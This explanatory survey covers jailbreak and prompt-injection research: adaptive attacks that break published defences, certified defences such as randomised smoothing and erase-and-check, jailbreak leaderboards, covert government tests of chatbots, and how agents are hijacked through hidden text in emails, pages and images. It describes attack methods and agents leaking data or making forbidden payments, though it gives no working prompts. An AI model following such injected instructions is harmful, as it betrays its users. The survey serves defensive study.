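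The table shows prompt injection results on 80 cases from AgentDojo, a simulated workplace where an AI agent uses tools such as email and chat. The fixed attack is a template that comes with AgentDojo. The adaptive attack is the pool search, which counts as successful if any of its queries made the agent carry out the attacker's task.

| Defence | Gemini 2.5 Pro, fixed attack | Gemini 2.5 Pro, adaptive attack | GPT-5 Mini, adaptive attack | Ordinary tasks completed by Gemini |
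|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 100% | 75% | 74% |
| Spotlighting | 28% | 99% | 47% | 75% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | 21% | 95% | 69% | 73% |
| Protect AI | 15% | 90% | 81% | 39% |
| PIGuard | 0% | 71% | 49% | 39% |
| PromptGuard | 26% | 94% | 75% | 72% |
| Model Armor | 28% | 90% | 56% | 59% |
| MELON | 0% | 89% | 71% | 58% |

The fixed attack never worked on GPT-5 Mini, with or without a defence. MetaSecAlign isn't in the table because it is itself a model, a tuned version of Llama 3.3 70B. Its developers had reported a 2% success rate for AgentDojo's fixed attacks, and the pool search raised this to 96%. On jailbreaks, the reinforcement-learning attack succeeded on 98% of requests against RPO and 100% against Circuit Breakers.

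The difference between fixed and adaptive attacks is largest for PIGuard and MELON. For Spotlighting, it is smaller than Nasr and colleagues suggest. They mention fixed-attack success rates as low as 1%, but Spotlighting reached 1% only when combined with MetaSecAlign, which already resisted the fixed attack. On Gemini, the fixed attack worked almost as often with Spotlighting as with no defence, so even this weak test should have raised doubts.

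Nasr and colleagues write that prompting defences add no robustness, but on GPT-5 Mini, Spotlighting cut the success rate of adaptive attacks from 75% to 47%, a larger gap than chance would usually produce in 80 cases. They believe that a bigger search budget would break GPT-5 Mini too. That is plausible, since they ran the search only once per case, but they didn't test it.

As a group, people did better than the automated search. On 29 combinations of task, model and defence that both attempted, the search succeeded in 69%, while at least one participant succeeded in every one. This comparison favours the people because many of them worked on each combination. Of the three people who attempted all 29, the best succeeded in 75% and the other two scored below the search.

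### Budgets, costs and layers

Real attackers may not have the resources used in the retest. Limbach, Dornbusch and colleagues (2026), in *All you need to break LLMs are Black-Box, Adapting, Efficient, Transferable, Harmful*, call its computation unrealistic, and Nasr and colleagues say they wanted to know whether a defence can be broken, not how hard it is to break. The objection has some force against the reinforcement-learning attack, which ran 32 sessions of five tries for each test case and started from a private model without safety training. It has much less force against the pool search, which took a median of between 13 and 110 queries when it succeeded, depending on the model and defence.

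A stronger objection is that the search had access to each filter's confidence score, which a company can keep secret. But secrecy may not help much. On Llama 3.3 70B, the search beat MELON 76% of the time without information about how MELON works and 95% of the time with full information.

Companies can also suspend attackers' accounts. OpenAI suspended the account of Limbach and colleagues during early experiments, even though they had research access for this kind of testing. A suspension stops a long search on the product itself, but it doesn't stop an attacker who searches on an open model and then tries the results on the product.

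Another reply is that a defence only has to make attacks require much more effort. The human competition offers some support for this. On one task, 11.1% of submissions succeeded against Gemini 2.5 Pro with reasoning when it had no defence, and 0.4% succeeded when it had MELON, so an attacker would need about 250 tries instead of nine. But on another task, the success rate against Gemini 2.5 Flash rose from 9.3% to 23.8% with PromptGuard. The filter is very unlikely to have helped the attackers, so practice or luck probably explains the rise, and may also explain part of the fall with MELON.

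In the automated search, MELON raised the median number of queries on GPT-5 Mini from 58 to 110. About fifty more queries won't deter an attacker after something valuable. Some defences also make the agent less useful. PIGuard was the hardest to beat on Gemini, but it nearly halved the share of ordinary tasks that the agent completed.

Layered defences help most when their failures are unrelated. Two layers that each miss one attack in ten would then together miss one in a hundred. An adaptive attacker can raise that rate by searching for inputs that both layers miss. Nasr and colleagues conclude that stacking filters doesn't solve the problem, though they give no success rates for stacked filters. They do give rates for MetaSecAlign combined with other defences. Against PIGuard, the search succeeded 61% of the time with the ordinary Llama 3.3 70B and 64% with MetaSecAlign, so the extra training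 didn't help there. Against MELON, MetaSecAlign reduced the rate from 95% to 84%.

The retest left out one family of defences, which includes a system called CaMeL. In these designs, an agent fixes its plan before it reads any untrusted text, so the text can't add a step. Nasr and colleagues skipped them because the attack was bound to fail in most of the chosen cases. They add that such designs suit only some tasks. An agent often has to read a message before it knows what to do. Still, this protection doesn't depend on a model recognising an attack, which is what failed in the 12 defences that were retested.

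### A standard strong attack for language models

Retests like this take experts and a lot of work. Limbach and colleagues tried to build a language-model equivalent of AutoAttack, an attack on image classifiers that others can run without redesigning it. Tramèr and colleagues had warned that adaptive attacks can't be automated, because no single strategy would have broken all 13 defences they tested. Limbach and colleagues therefore set the more modest aim of building an attack that adjusts itself to the target's replies.

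The method, IHO, trains one language model to attack another. In each of several rounds, the attacking model writes short prompts, a StrongREJECT judge scores the target's replies, and training makes the attacker more likely to write prompts like those whose replies scored well. Since IHO needs only the replies, it can treat a model and its filters as a single unit.

Limbach and colleagues trained the attacker on 60 requests from JailbreakBench and tested it on those 60 and the other 40. The table compares it with the best earlier attack on each target. A request counted as broken if any of up to 512 responses scored above 0.8 out of 1.

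| Target | Best earlier attack, 60 requests | IHO, 60 requests | Best earlier attack, 40 new requests | IHO, 40 new requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 92% | 87% | 88% | 97% |
| Qwen2.5 7B with a filter | 38% | 55% | 55% | 65% |
| Llama 3 8B | 73% | 73% | 72% | 80% |
| Llama 3 8B, Circuit Breakers | 32% | 62% | 25% | 72% |
| Llama 3 8B, Circuit Breakers and a filter | 13% | 35% | 20% | 57% |
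| Llama 3 8B, adversarial training (LAT) | 22% | 55% | 38% | 45% |
| Llama 3 8B, adversarial training (CAT) | 42% | 57% | 45% | 53% |

IHO improves on older attacks mainly against defended models, since the older attacks already break undefended ones. With only 40 new requests, a lead of seven or eight points could be due to chance. Adding the filter lowered IHO's success rate by 15 to 32 points, but more than a third of requests still got through Circuit Breakers and the filter combined.

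The group also attacked GLM-5.3-Flash, a commercial reasoning model whose provider runs an undisclosed filter. With 128 attempts per request, an attacker trained on GLM itself succeeded on 85% of requests, and one trained only on Qwen2.5 32B, an open model, succeeded on 92.5%. The better of two earlier attacks succeeded on 27.5%. Attackers transferred less well between models that differed greatly in robustness.

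All these rates come from the kind of judge that guided the training, so IHO may have partly learned to exploit the judge's errors. One of the researchers labelled a sample of flagged responses without knowing which attack or model had produced them. The corrected success rates were lower, but IHO's were still higher than those of the earlier attacks. In the worst case, the judge had overstated the rate by 213%, so a true rate of 25% would be reported as 78%. The correction assumes that the judge's errors on different responses to the same request are independent. If the judge makes the same mistake on every response to a request, the corrected rate is still too high.

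IHO also falls short of the worst case. It broke Circuit Breakers on 62% to 72% of requests, while the reinforcement-learning attack of Nasr and colleagues succeeded on every request in its own test. The two tests used different requests and judges, and the second attacker could see the target's token probabilities, so the success rates aren't directly comparable. Still, a developer who ran only IHO could overestimate a defence, as with AutoAttack.

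### A guarantee for images: randomised smoothing

A successful attack proves that a model's worst case is at least that bad. Showing that it is no worse than some limit requires a mathematical proof, called a certificate. Schwinn, Scholten and colleagues (2025) note in *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives* that the gap between what attacks show and what certificates prove is wide even for image classifiers, and they expect it to be wider for language models.

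Randomised smoothing gives a certificate for any image classifier, however large. In *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019) build a smoothed classifier from an ordinary one. To classify a picture x, the smoothed classifier makes many copies of it, adds random noise with standard deviation s to every colour value (on a scale from 0 to 1), and returns the class the ordinary classifier gives most often. This class is denoted A, with probability pA, and the runner-up is B, with probability pB.

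When an attacker adds a change δ, the noisy copies centre on x + δ instead of x. The length of the change, ‖δ‖, is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to the colour values. Nobody knows how the ordinary classifier divides up the space of possible pictures, so the proof assumes the worst division that fits pA and pB. Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below z, and Φ⁻¹(p) is the point with a share p below it.

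1. Along the direction of δ, the noise follows a bell curve with standard deviation s. The attack shifts this curve by ‖δ‖/s standard deviations.
2. The worst case for A is a flat boundary at right angles to δ, with all of A's region on the side that the attack moves away from. The region holds a share pA of the copies, so the boundary lies Φ⁻¹(pA) standard deviations ahead of x. After the shift it is closer by ‖δ‖/s, and A's probability falls to Φ(Φ⁻¹(pA) − ‖δ‖/s).
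3. The worst case for B has its whole region on the side that the attack moves towards. B's probability rises to Φ(Φ⁻¹(pB) + ‖δ‖/s).
4. A therefore stays ahead as long as Φ⁻¹(pA) − ‖δ‖/s is greater than Φ⁻¹(pB) + ‖δ‖/s.

Solving for ‖δ‖ gives the certified radius. No change shorter than

R = (s/2)(Φ⁻¹(pA) − Φ⁻¹(pB))

can alter the smoothed classifier's answer, whatever method the attacker uses. Nothing better is possible from pA and pB alone, because for any longer change there is some classifier with the same two probabilities that would fail.

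With s = 0.25, pA = 0.9 and pB = 0.1, Φ⁻¹ gives 1.28 and −1.28, so R is about 0.32. A colour picture of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 colour values. Changing each by 16/255, the budget in many of the attacks described earlier, gives a length of √150,528 × 16/255, or about 24.3, some 76 times the certified radius. Changing each by only 1/255 gives a length of 1.5, nearly five times the radius. The certificate covers larger changes to individual values if they affect only a few pixels.

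More noise raises R as long as the classifier can still recognise the picture, which gets harder. On ImageNet, Cohen and colleagues got these results with the best noise level for each radius:

| Certified radius | Correct and certified | Correct without an attack |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 49% | 67% |
| 1.0 | 37% | 57% |
| 2.0 | 19% | 57% |
| 3.0 | 12% | 44% |

The two probabilities also have to be estimated by sampling, which limits the radius further. If the classifier gives the same answer on every one of 1,000 noisy copies, then with 99.9% confidence pA is at least 99.3%, which certifies a radius of about 0.62 at s = 0.25. A larger radius requires more noise or more copies, and each copy requires another run of the model.

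### Guarantees for text

*Provable Defense Framework for LLM Jailbreaks via Noise-Augumented Alignment* (2026) points out that adding a small amount of Gaussian noise to a word makes no sense. Defences for text therefore change or delete characters and tokens at random. A chatbot also has no fixed list of classes to choose from, so these defences certify a yes-or-no verdict, such as whether a prompt is harmful or whether an attack gets through.

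SmoothLLM, which Robey and colleagues published in 2023, makes several copies of a prompt and randomly changes a fixed share of the characters in each. The model answers every copy, a judge decides which answers are jailbreaks, and the system returns an answer that agrees with the majority. Its guarantee assumes that the attacker's added text is "k-unstable", meaning that it always fails once k or more of its characters have changed. The chance that random changes hit at least k of those characters can then be calculated by counting combinations.

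Kumarappan and Mehrotra (2025), in *Towards Realistic Guarantees*, tested this assumption on Llama 2 7B and Vicuna 7B, and it failed. As they changed more characters, the success rate of attacks fell along a curve that flattened out above zero. For GCG on Llama 2 it roughly followed

0.292 × e^(−0.376k) + 0.013,

so about 1.3% of attacks would survive any number of changes. They replace the assumption with a weaker one, that an attack survives k or more changes with probability at most ε.

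In their worked example, a prompt has 240 characters, 100 of them the attacker's, and SmoothLLM changes 24 of the 240. They choose ε = 0.05, which the curve reaches at k = 6. At least six of the changes land in the attacker's text 97.8% of the time, so a single copy defeats the attack with probability at least 0.95 × 0.978, or about 93%. For a vote over ten copies, the formula gives a probability above 99.99% of stopping the attack.

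That last step is shaky because the formula needs ε to hold for each attack separately, while the curve gives an average over many attacks. If 5% of attacks survive almost any change and the rest never do, the average is still 5%, but those 5% get past the vote however many copies it uses. The certificate also assumes that the attacker doesn't adapt to SmoothLLM. An attacker who did would look for prompts that survive typing errors, and according to the paper, PAIR's plain-language prompts already survive more changes than GCG's.

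*Certifying LLM Safety against Adversarial Prompting* (Kumar, Agarwal and colleagues, 2023) describes erase-and-check, which uses a filter that labels prompts as harmful or safe. The procedure checks the whole prompt, then deletes up to d tokens from the end, one at a time, checking again after each deletion. If the filter flags any version, the system rejects the prompt. Suppose an attacker adds up to d tokens to the end of a harmful request that the filter would flag. One of the checked versions is then the original request, so the system must reject the prompt, whatever the added tokens are. This guarantee needs no assumption about how fragile the attack is.

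The share of harmful prompts with this guarantee therefore equals the share that the filter flags when nobody is attacking. It was 92% for a filter based on Llama 2 and 100% for DistilBERT, a small classifier that the researchers trained on prompts from the same collection. With d = 20, the system still accepted 97% and 98% of safe prompts, respectively.

The proof is sound, but it covers only attacks in which the harmful request appears word for word and the filter recognises it. It does not cover paraphrases, translations, or requests spread over several messages. The number of checks also grows quickly as the guarantee is extended to more kinds of added text. For a prompt of 100 tokens and d = 20, the system runs 21 checks if the attacker can add text only at the end, about 2,000 if the attacker can insert one block anywhere, and more than 10²⁰ if the attacker can scatter the tokens.

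The noise-augmented framework of 2026 randomly removes parts of the prompt and is meant to guarantee robustness to a fixed number of changes. *Guaranteed Jailbreaking Defense via Disrupt-and-Rectify Smoothing* (2026) gives a theoretical analysis of smoothing defences in general, and reports that its own version works against adaptive attacks and on closed models. A guarantee limited to a fixed number of changes does not cover an attacker who writes the whole prompt from scratch, as most jailbreakers do.

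### An argument that some prompt always works

In *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models*, Wolf, Avnery and colleagues (2023) prove that, under certain conditions, a prompt can always bring back bad behaviour that training has made rare but not removed.

The first premise is that the model is a mixture of two sources of text, a badly behaved one with a small weight α and a well-behaved one with weight 1 − α. The bad source must stay bad on average whatever the prompt. The second premise is that the two sources remain distinguishable. Each further sentence that the bad source generates must, on average, be at least e^β times as probable under the bad source as under the good one.

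The argument is then an application of Bayes' rule. Before any prompt, the odds that the model is drawing on the bad source are α to 1 − α. Each sentence in the style of the bad source multiplies the odds by about e^β. After n sentences they are about αe^(βn) to 1, which passes even odds when n reaches log(1/α)/β. To bring the model's average behaviour within ε of the bad source's, the theorem needs a prompt of

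(1/β)(log(1/α) + log(1/ε) + log 4)

sentences. Because α enters through its logarithm, making bad behaviour much rarer lengthens the prompt only a little. With log(1/α) = 20, which is a weight of about two in a billion, and with β = 10 and ε = 0.01, the formula gives 2.6, so three sentences are enough. Both values lie within the ranges that Wolf and colleagues estimated from Llama models.

Wolf and colleagues extend the result to common safeguards. With a system message, the attacker's prompt must be longer by an amount proportional to the message's length. Choosing the best of n responses adds only (log n)/β sentences. In an experiment, Llama 2 13B Chat lost its trained "agreeableness" after being prompted with a few sentences from a version tuned to be disagreeable. Estimates of β were about five times as high for the chat model as for the model before alignment. They conjecture that alignment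 may make bad behaviour rarer but easier to bring out.

It is not known whether real models meet the theorem's premises. It is plausible that α is above zero, since a language model gives almost any text some probability, but it is much harder to accept that a model contains a component that stays bad under every prompt. Nobody can extract such a component, and the experiments used a separately tuned model in its place. The theorem covers models with fixed weights and no filter on inputs or outputs, and it allows prompts of any length. It therefore doesn't contradict erase-and-check, which uses a separate filter and covers only limited additions. But it gives a reason to doubt that training alone can rule out jailbreaks.

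### What a test without successes proves

Without a certificate, a developer can still report that many attacks failed. Suppose each attempt succeeds with probability p, independently of the others. The chance that 300 attempts all fail is (1 − p)^300. Setting this to 5% gives

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/300) ≈ 0.0099.

If a model fails in none of 300 attempts, the developer can say with 95% confidence that the true failure rate is below about 1%, because a higher rate would produce a clean result less than 5% of the time. As a rule of thumb, the upper limit is 3 divided by the number of attempts, so a limit of one in a million takes three million attempts without a failure.

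A limit of 1% per attempt offers little reassurance if attackers can retry hundreds of times. The limit also depends on how many harmful responses the judge catches. One of the small models in Gao's tests caught only 17.4%. If a judge like that flags nothing in 300 attempts, the true rate could still be as high as about 5.7%.

The attempts must also be independent. Three hundred rewordings of one template may all fail for the same reason, and would then provide little more information than a single attempt. Thirty tries at each of ten requests are also weak evidence about an eleventh.

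Even with independent attempts and a perfect judge, the limit applies only to attacks drawn in the same way as those tested. In Nasr and colleagues' experiments, the fixed attack failed in all 80 cases on GPT-5 Mini with no added defence. By the same formula, that attack's success rate on similar cases is below 3.7% with 95% confidence, but the adaptive search succeeded in 75% of the cases tested.

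## Tests of deployed assistants and agents

Someone who types a question into ChatGPT or Claude is using a product that includes more than the model. The company adds instructions to the conversation, and separate filters may check the user's message before it reaches the model and the reply before the user sees it. The company may also monitor accounts and suspend suspicious ones. A test of the product measures all of these together.

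### Testing a product instead of a model

Testers with inside access can work out which part of a system failed. CyberScoop reports that when the UK's AI Security Institute helped test GPT-5 and ChatGPT Agent, OpenAI gave the institute prototypes of its safeguards, models without guardrails, and access to its internal monitoring models. Outside testers see only the final result and often can't tell whether a refusal came from the model or a filter.

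Suppose an input filter misses 30% of attacks, the model complies with 40% of those, and an output filter misses 20% of the harmful replies. The attack success rate is 0.3 × 0.4 × 0.2, or 2.4%. An unfiltered model that complies with 2.4% of attacks would get the same score, but an attacker who bypassed both filters would succeed 40% of the time on the filtered product.

Results are also hard to repeat, because a company can change any part of a product without announcing it. According to the Center for AI Safety's *AISN #76*, restrictions on Claude Fable 5 began in June 2026 over a jailbreak, and the model returned after Anthropic addressed it. Anthropic runs classifiers alongside the model to detect and block dangerous cybersecurity uses. Tests from before and after the restrictions therefore measured different products with the same name. Account suspensions can also end a test early, as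 happened to Limbach and colleagues. Anyone who keeps a copy of an open model's weights can repeat a test years later.

### The price of a reliable jailbreak

FAR.AI, a nonprofit that studies AI safety, tries to express a product's robustness as a price. *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026) breaks known jailbreaks into 67 building blocks: 23 ways to frame a request, 21 additions such as a persona or a false claim of authority, 17 disguises such as encodings, and 6 follow-up messages. These can form more than 100 million combinations. FAR.AI tested 1,000 random combinations and another 500 chosen by one experienced red-teamer (a person who attacks systems to test them).

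The attacks carried 360 harmful requests, 72 in each of five domains: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosives, and cyber. Testing every combination on every request would have cost too much, so each went through up to three stages, separately for each model and domain:

1. Try the combination on 8 requests, and continue if it works on at least half.
2. Try it on 24 new requests, and again continue if it works on at least half.
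3. Try it on all 72 requests, and count it as a universal jailbreak if it works on at least 75%.

GPT-5.4-mini judged whether each response complied, addressed the request and contained enough of the harmful details on a prepared list. All the tests ran through the companies' programming interfaces (APIs) in June and July 2026.

| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random combinations | Among 500 expert combinations | Average cost per universal jailbreak, random search |
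|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | none found |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | none found |

The average cost is the total spent on random search divided by the number of universal jailbreaks found. The figures imply that FAR.AI spent about $3,700 on Grok and $5,000 on Gemini. They exclude the work of building the toolkit, so they are better for comparing models than for estimating what an attacker would pay. The cost also depends heavily on skill. On Grok, 77% of the expert's combinations were universal jailbreaks, compared with 6% of the random ones.

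A separate estimate covers an attacker who tests combinations one by one and stops at the first reliable one. In every domain except biology, this would cost $102 to $206 for Grok and $307 to $581 for Gemini. In biology, random search found no universal jailbreak on either model. FAR.AI's launch post, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), claims that $58 was enough for an attack that worked on Grok "across every domain we tested". The technical report contradicts this, because even the expert's combinations included no universal jailbreak for Grok 4.5 in biology.

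### What it means that two models held

None of the 1,500 combinations reached the 75% threshold in any domain against Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol. An attack that worked on half of the requests would not have counted, although it could still help someone who needs only one answer. Timm and colleagues also excluded attacks that adapt to the target's replies, because these are too expensive to run at that scale. Adaptive attacks broke most of the published defences that Nasr and colleagues retested.

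The leaderboard lists the cost of breaking these two models as more than $14,200. This is a statistical estimate, not the budget at which testing stopped. Testing ended when all 1,500 combinations had been through the stages. If none of 1,000 random combinations works, then with 95% confidence no more than about 3 in 1,000 of all combinations do. An attacker would therefore have to try at least 333 on average to find one that works, and FAR.AI converts that effort into dollars.

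The exact figure of $14,200 is doubtful. Under FAR.AI's formula, it should vary with the price of a query and with how the attacker screens combinations. But the tables list the same amount for every model and domain without a universal jailbreak, whether or not the attacker screens first.

A limit of 3 in 1,000 would also allow about 300,000 universal jailbreaks among 100 million combinations. The expert's results make a number that high less likely, because all 500 of the expert's combinations failed on these two models, while most worked on Grok.

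The counts are probably too low because the judge missed many successful attacks. FAR.AI's staff labelled 600 responses and, after reviewing the disagreements, found that the judge had flagged 2.3% of the failed attacks as successful and missed 23.6% of the successful ones. If it missed successes at that rate everywhere, an attack that worked on every request would score 76.4%, barely above the threshold. In biology it missed 20 of 60 successes, so a perfect attack would score about 67% and fail. The judge must miss fewer successes among the most effective attacks, since it still found 385 universal jailbreaks on Grok. But its misses in biology make Grok's clean result there weaker evidence of safety.

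Undetected successful attacks are less likely to explain the results of the Claude and GPT models. The staff's sample included 200 randomly chosen responses from the earlier Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, and none counted as a successful attack after the review.

### DeepSeek-V4-Pro

In May 2026, FAR.AI had tested DeepSeek-V4-Pro, an open model, through its developer's API. The model refused every harmful request that came without an attack. Struppek, McIntyre and Pelrine (2026), in *Security Stress Test*, then tried three simple attacks:

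| Attack | Success rate | Attacker's time |
|---|---|---|
| A jailbreak already public on social media | 100% | 15 minutes |
| A false claim of special authority | 99.6% | 45 minutes |
| Text placed at the start of the model's own reply | 99.6% | 150 minutes |

Attack success rates in individual domains ranged from 98% to 100%. The public jailbreak had appeared for the previous version, DeepSeek-V3.2, and worked unchanged on the new one. The model kept nearly all of its ability in biology, chemistry and coding while jailbroken.

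The same model appeared much more resistant in a test with older attacks. Ubicloud, a cloud company, tested DeepSeek-V4-Pro with PAIR and GCG attacks from JailbreakBench and scored it 93.5 out of 100 for resisting jailbreaks. A buyer who saw only this score would probably think the model was well protected. DeepSeek can add filters to its own service, but it can't fix the copies that people have already downloaded.

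### The chance of a break per attempt

The *Frontier Hazard Tracker* from Gray Swan, a company that tests AI security, gives the chance that a single attempt breaks a model's safeguards, using both one-message and multi-message attacks. Gray Swan keeps the test requests private so that they don't end up in training data. The last column of the table shows what the chemical figures would imply if an attacker made 50 independent attempts, each with the same chance of success.

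| Model | Chemical misuse, one attempt | Biological misuse, one attempt | Chemical misuse, 50 independent attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 1.4% | 2.9% | 51% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 2.3% | 3.3% | 69% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 5.7% | 6.2% | 95% |

For GPT-6.2 Astra, the last figure is 1 − 0.986^50, or about 51%, which assumes 50 independent attempts with a 1.4% chance of success each. Real attempts are not independent, because some requests and some attacks are much more likely to succeed than others, so simply repeating attempts would give an average success rate between 1.4% and 51%.

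An attacker who learns from each refusal can do better than 51%. One whose account is suspended after ten attempts may do much worse.

Gray Swan also pays people to attack models in public competitions, where success seems to be uneven. According to its November 2026 figures, 4,508 people made 5.7 million attempts, an average of more than 1,200 each. Of these attempts, 157,308 (2.8%) broke a model, but only 1,179 people (26%) had any success. If every attempt had an independent 2.8% chance of success, about 99% of those who made 150 attempts would have succeeded at least once. Many participants probably gave up after a few messages, which would explain part of why so few succeeded. But the successful ones averaged 133 breaks each, so skill and the reuse of working prompts probably mattered a great deal.

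The break rate in that competition ranged from 0.3% for GPT-6.1 Terra to 11.4% for Nemotron 3.5 Super VL. These rates can't be compared directly with the ones in the table, because participants chose their own attacks.

### Refusing harmful requests and answering harmless ones

Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) introduces an index that penalises a product for refusing harmless requests, which FAR.AI's leaderboard and Gray Swan's break rate do not. It combines four public tests with one of the company's own, which applies common jailbreak techniques. The score is an average of the share of harmful requests a model refuses and the share of harmless ones it answers, with more weight on refusals.

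The relative weight given to refusing harmful requests and answering harmless ones can decide which model ranks higher. Suppose model A refuses 98% of harmful requests and answers 70% of harmless ones, while model B refuses 90% and answers 95%. In a weighted average where refusals count double, A scores 88.7 and B 91.7. If refusals count five times as much, A scores 93.3 and B 90.8. Neither weighting is objectively right. A hospital that needs help with toxicology may prefer B, while a government worried about chemical weapons may prefer A.

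Artificial Analysis tests closed models through their developers' own services, but runs open models locally without safety filters. This is reasonable for modelling a determined attacker, who can download an open model and leave the filters off. The results are less useful to a company that plans to use an open model behind a filter, because the filter could make the product considerably safer than the model tested alone.

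The three scoring systems could rank the same two models differently even if every judge were perfect. For example, if each of 1,000 attacks works on 5% of requests to the first model, that model has a break rate of 5% per attempt but no universal jailbreak. If one of those attacks works on every request to the second model and the others never work, its break rate is only 0.1%, but attackers can share the one universal jailbreak. The second model would do better on a measure like Gray Swan's and worse on FAR.AI's. Artificial Analysis could reverse the order again if one of the models refused many harmless requests.

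### Covert tests by the US government

Automated tests send fixed requests at high speed, which is not how most people use a chatbot. In spring 2026, investigators from the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, posed as ordinary users of ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence*, published in November 2026, reports that all four produced information that could help someone plan an attack. Two gave information about an explosive device intended to cause mass casualties, and the other two gave information about attacks on the electrical grid. Getting the information took less than 12 hours in each case.

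All four products' safeguards refused requests, removed information or suspended an account at some point, but the investigators bypassed them with common techniques. The investigators checked the information they obtained through research, surveillance and interviews with experts.

*AI Safety Can Be Lied To* (Brinsa, 2026) describes the procedure in more detail. GAO randomly assigned two products to each scenario and planned to stop after 24 working hours without a result. The investigators started with prompts from published sources. These failed on all four products, and the investigators then improvised based on the replies. They used free accounts at first and later paid for some subscriptions to get higher usage limits. One company suspended the covert account, but only after testing ended.

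The four cases show that each product's safeguards could fail in a realistic conversation, but not how often this happens. If they were a random sample of such tests, four successes out of four would mean, at 95% confidence, that the true success rate could be as low as 47%. The tests also can't be used to rank the four products, because GAO didn't say which result belonged to which company and tested each product in only one scenario.

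GAO acknowledges that the information wasn't new but says the chatbots assembled it within hours instead of weeks or months. Its investigators had no comparison group that tried to plan the same attacks with only a search engine, so they could not measure how much time the chatbots saved. GAO also judged each plan by whether a person could probably carry it out, and it did not verify every step.

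According to Brinsa, OpenAI reviewed 325 ChatGPT responses from the test and found that three, less than 1%, fell short of its current policies. GAO still considered the information from the whole conversation usable. These findings are compatible because a few bad responses may provide enough information, and a series of responses that each look acceptable may add up to a plan. A test that scores messages one at a time can miss this.

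Cisco's researchers also used conversations to attack ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. The Next Web's *No AI model is fully resistant to bioweapon queries, Cisco found* reports that they got past the safeguards within five turns, with success rates as high as 88%. FAR.AI's attacks also included follow-up messages, but these were written in advance rather than in response to the model's answers.

### Grading how serious a jailbreak is

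A success rate counts a jailbreak that reveals a well-known fact the same as one that gives expert help with a weapon. Software security has a standard measure of severity, the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which rates flaws from 0 to 10. In November 2026, the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose founders include Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, proposed a similar system for jailbreaks. Ferreira (2026), in *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains*, reports that the proposed system grades a jailbreak by how much capability an attacker gains, how widely the jailbreak applies and how easy it is to use. Anthropic had already published an early draft of its own severity framework, developed with partner organisations.

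These criteria distinguish attacks that have similar success rates. The public jailbreak for DeepSeek-V4-Pro would probably rate as severe on all three. It left the model's abilities nearly intact, worked in every domain tested and took about 15 minutes to use. Best-of-N would rate much lower on scope and ease of use, because it may need thousands of attempts for one request and its successful prompts usually fail when sent again.

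The gain in capability is the hardest of the three to grade. Timm and colleagues checked that answers were specific and relevant, but not that they were accurate. To measure the gain, testers would need to have experts check the answers, and to compare what an attacker could do with and without the model. Publishing such an assessment in full could help attackers.

Who does the grading also matters. Gleave complains in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken* that AI companies contest the severity of reported jailbreaks and decide for themselves when to update their safeguards. He leads FAR.AI, which reports jailbreaks to these companies and tests models for many of them before release, so he has a stake in the dispute. A shared scale would at least make disagreements more specific, because a company would have to say whether it disputes the gain, the scope or the ease of use.

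### How agents get hijacked

An agent is a language model that can use tools, for instance to read email, browse the web or run programs. The model chooses an action, software carries it out, and the result goes back into the model's input before it chooses the next action. A web page the agent opens therefore ends up in the same sequence of tokens as the user's instructions, which makes prompt injection possible.

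Hostile instructions can reach an agent in several ways:

- **Text:** An email, a calendar entry or a comment in a shared document may contain a sentence addressed to the agent instead of the human reader.
- **Web pages:** A page can contain text that a browser doesn't display to people but that an agent receives when it reads the page's contents.
- **Images:** Some agents operate a computer by looking at screenshots, so they can read instructions that appear in a picture. A filter that checks only text would miss them. An attacker might also use faint noise of the kind that makes models misdescribe images, although screenshots full of text may be a harder target.

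The damage depends on what the agent is allowed to do. An agent that can only summarise web pages may give a false summary, while one that can also read private files and send messages may leak those files. Developers can reduce the risk by requiring the user to approve each message before the agent sends it. The model may still follow the hidden instruction, but the attack fails if the user notices and rejects the message.

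Prompt injection also lets an attacker make many attempts without sending a message for each one. A jailbreaker has to send every message, and the company can suspend the account. When someone puts hostile text on a popular web page, each agent that reads it is a new attempt. If 10,000 agents read the page and the injection works 0.5% of the time, it hijacks about 50 of them.

### Testing agents

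AgentDojo, which Nasr and colleagues used in their retests, is a simulated workplace for testing agents against planted instructions. Debenedetti and colleagues released it in 2024 with 97 ordinary tasks and 629 attack cases, set in an office, a chat service, a travel agency and a bank. Each attack case pairs a user's task with an attacker's goal. For example, a user asks the agent to pay a bill, and the bill's file contains an instruction to send money to someone else.

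Programs check the simulated accounts and messages to determine whether the agent completes the user's task without an attack, whether it still does so during an attack, and whether it carries out the attacker's goal. Without the first measure, an agent that can't use its tools properly would look secure, because it would also fail to carry out the attacker's instructions.

Ubicloud combined ten AgentDojo scenarios with cases from InjecAgent, another prompt injection test. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 100 out of 100 for resisting injection, followed by Kimi K2.6 at 99.8, Nemotron 3 Ultra at 99.4 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro at 59.0. DeepSeek's low score shows that published attacks work against it. The differences among the other three are too small to matter in such a limited test. Even a score of 100 is weak evidence of resistance to new attacks, as the adaptive retests on AgentDojo showed.

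Public competitions test agents against attackers who adapt. In 2025, Gray Swan and several partners, including the UK's AI Security Institute, invited people to attack 22 agents in 44 realistic scenarios. Participants submitted 1.8 million attacks, and more than 60,000 of them (about 3%) made an agent break a rule, for example by revealing private data or making a forbidden payment (Zou et al., 2025). But when the organisers turned the successful attacks into a benchmark, nearly all the agents broke most of the rules within 10 to 100 attempts. The organisers found little connection between an agent's robustness and its size or general ability.

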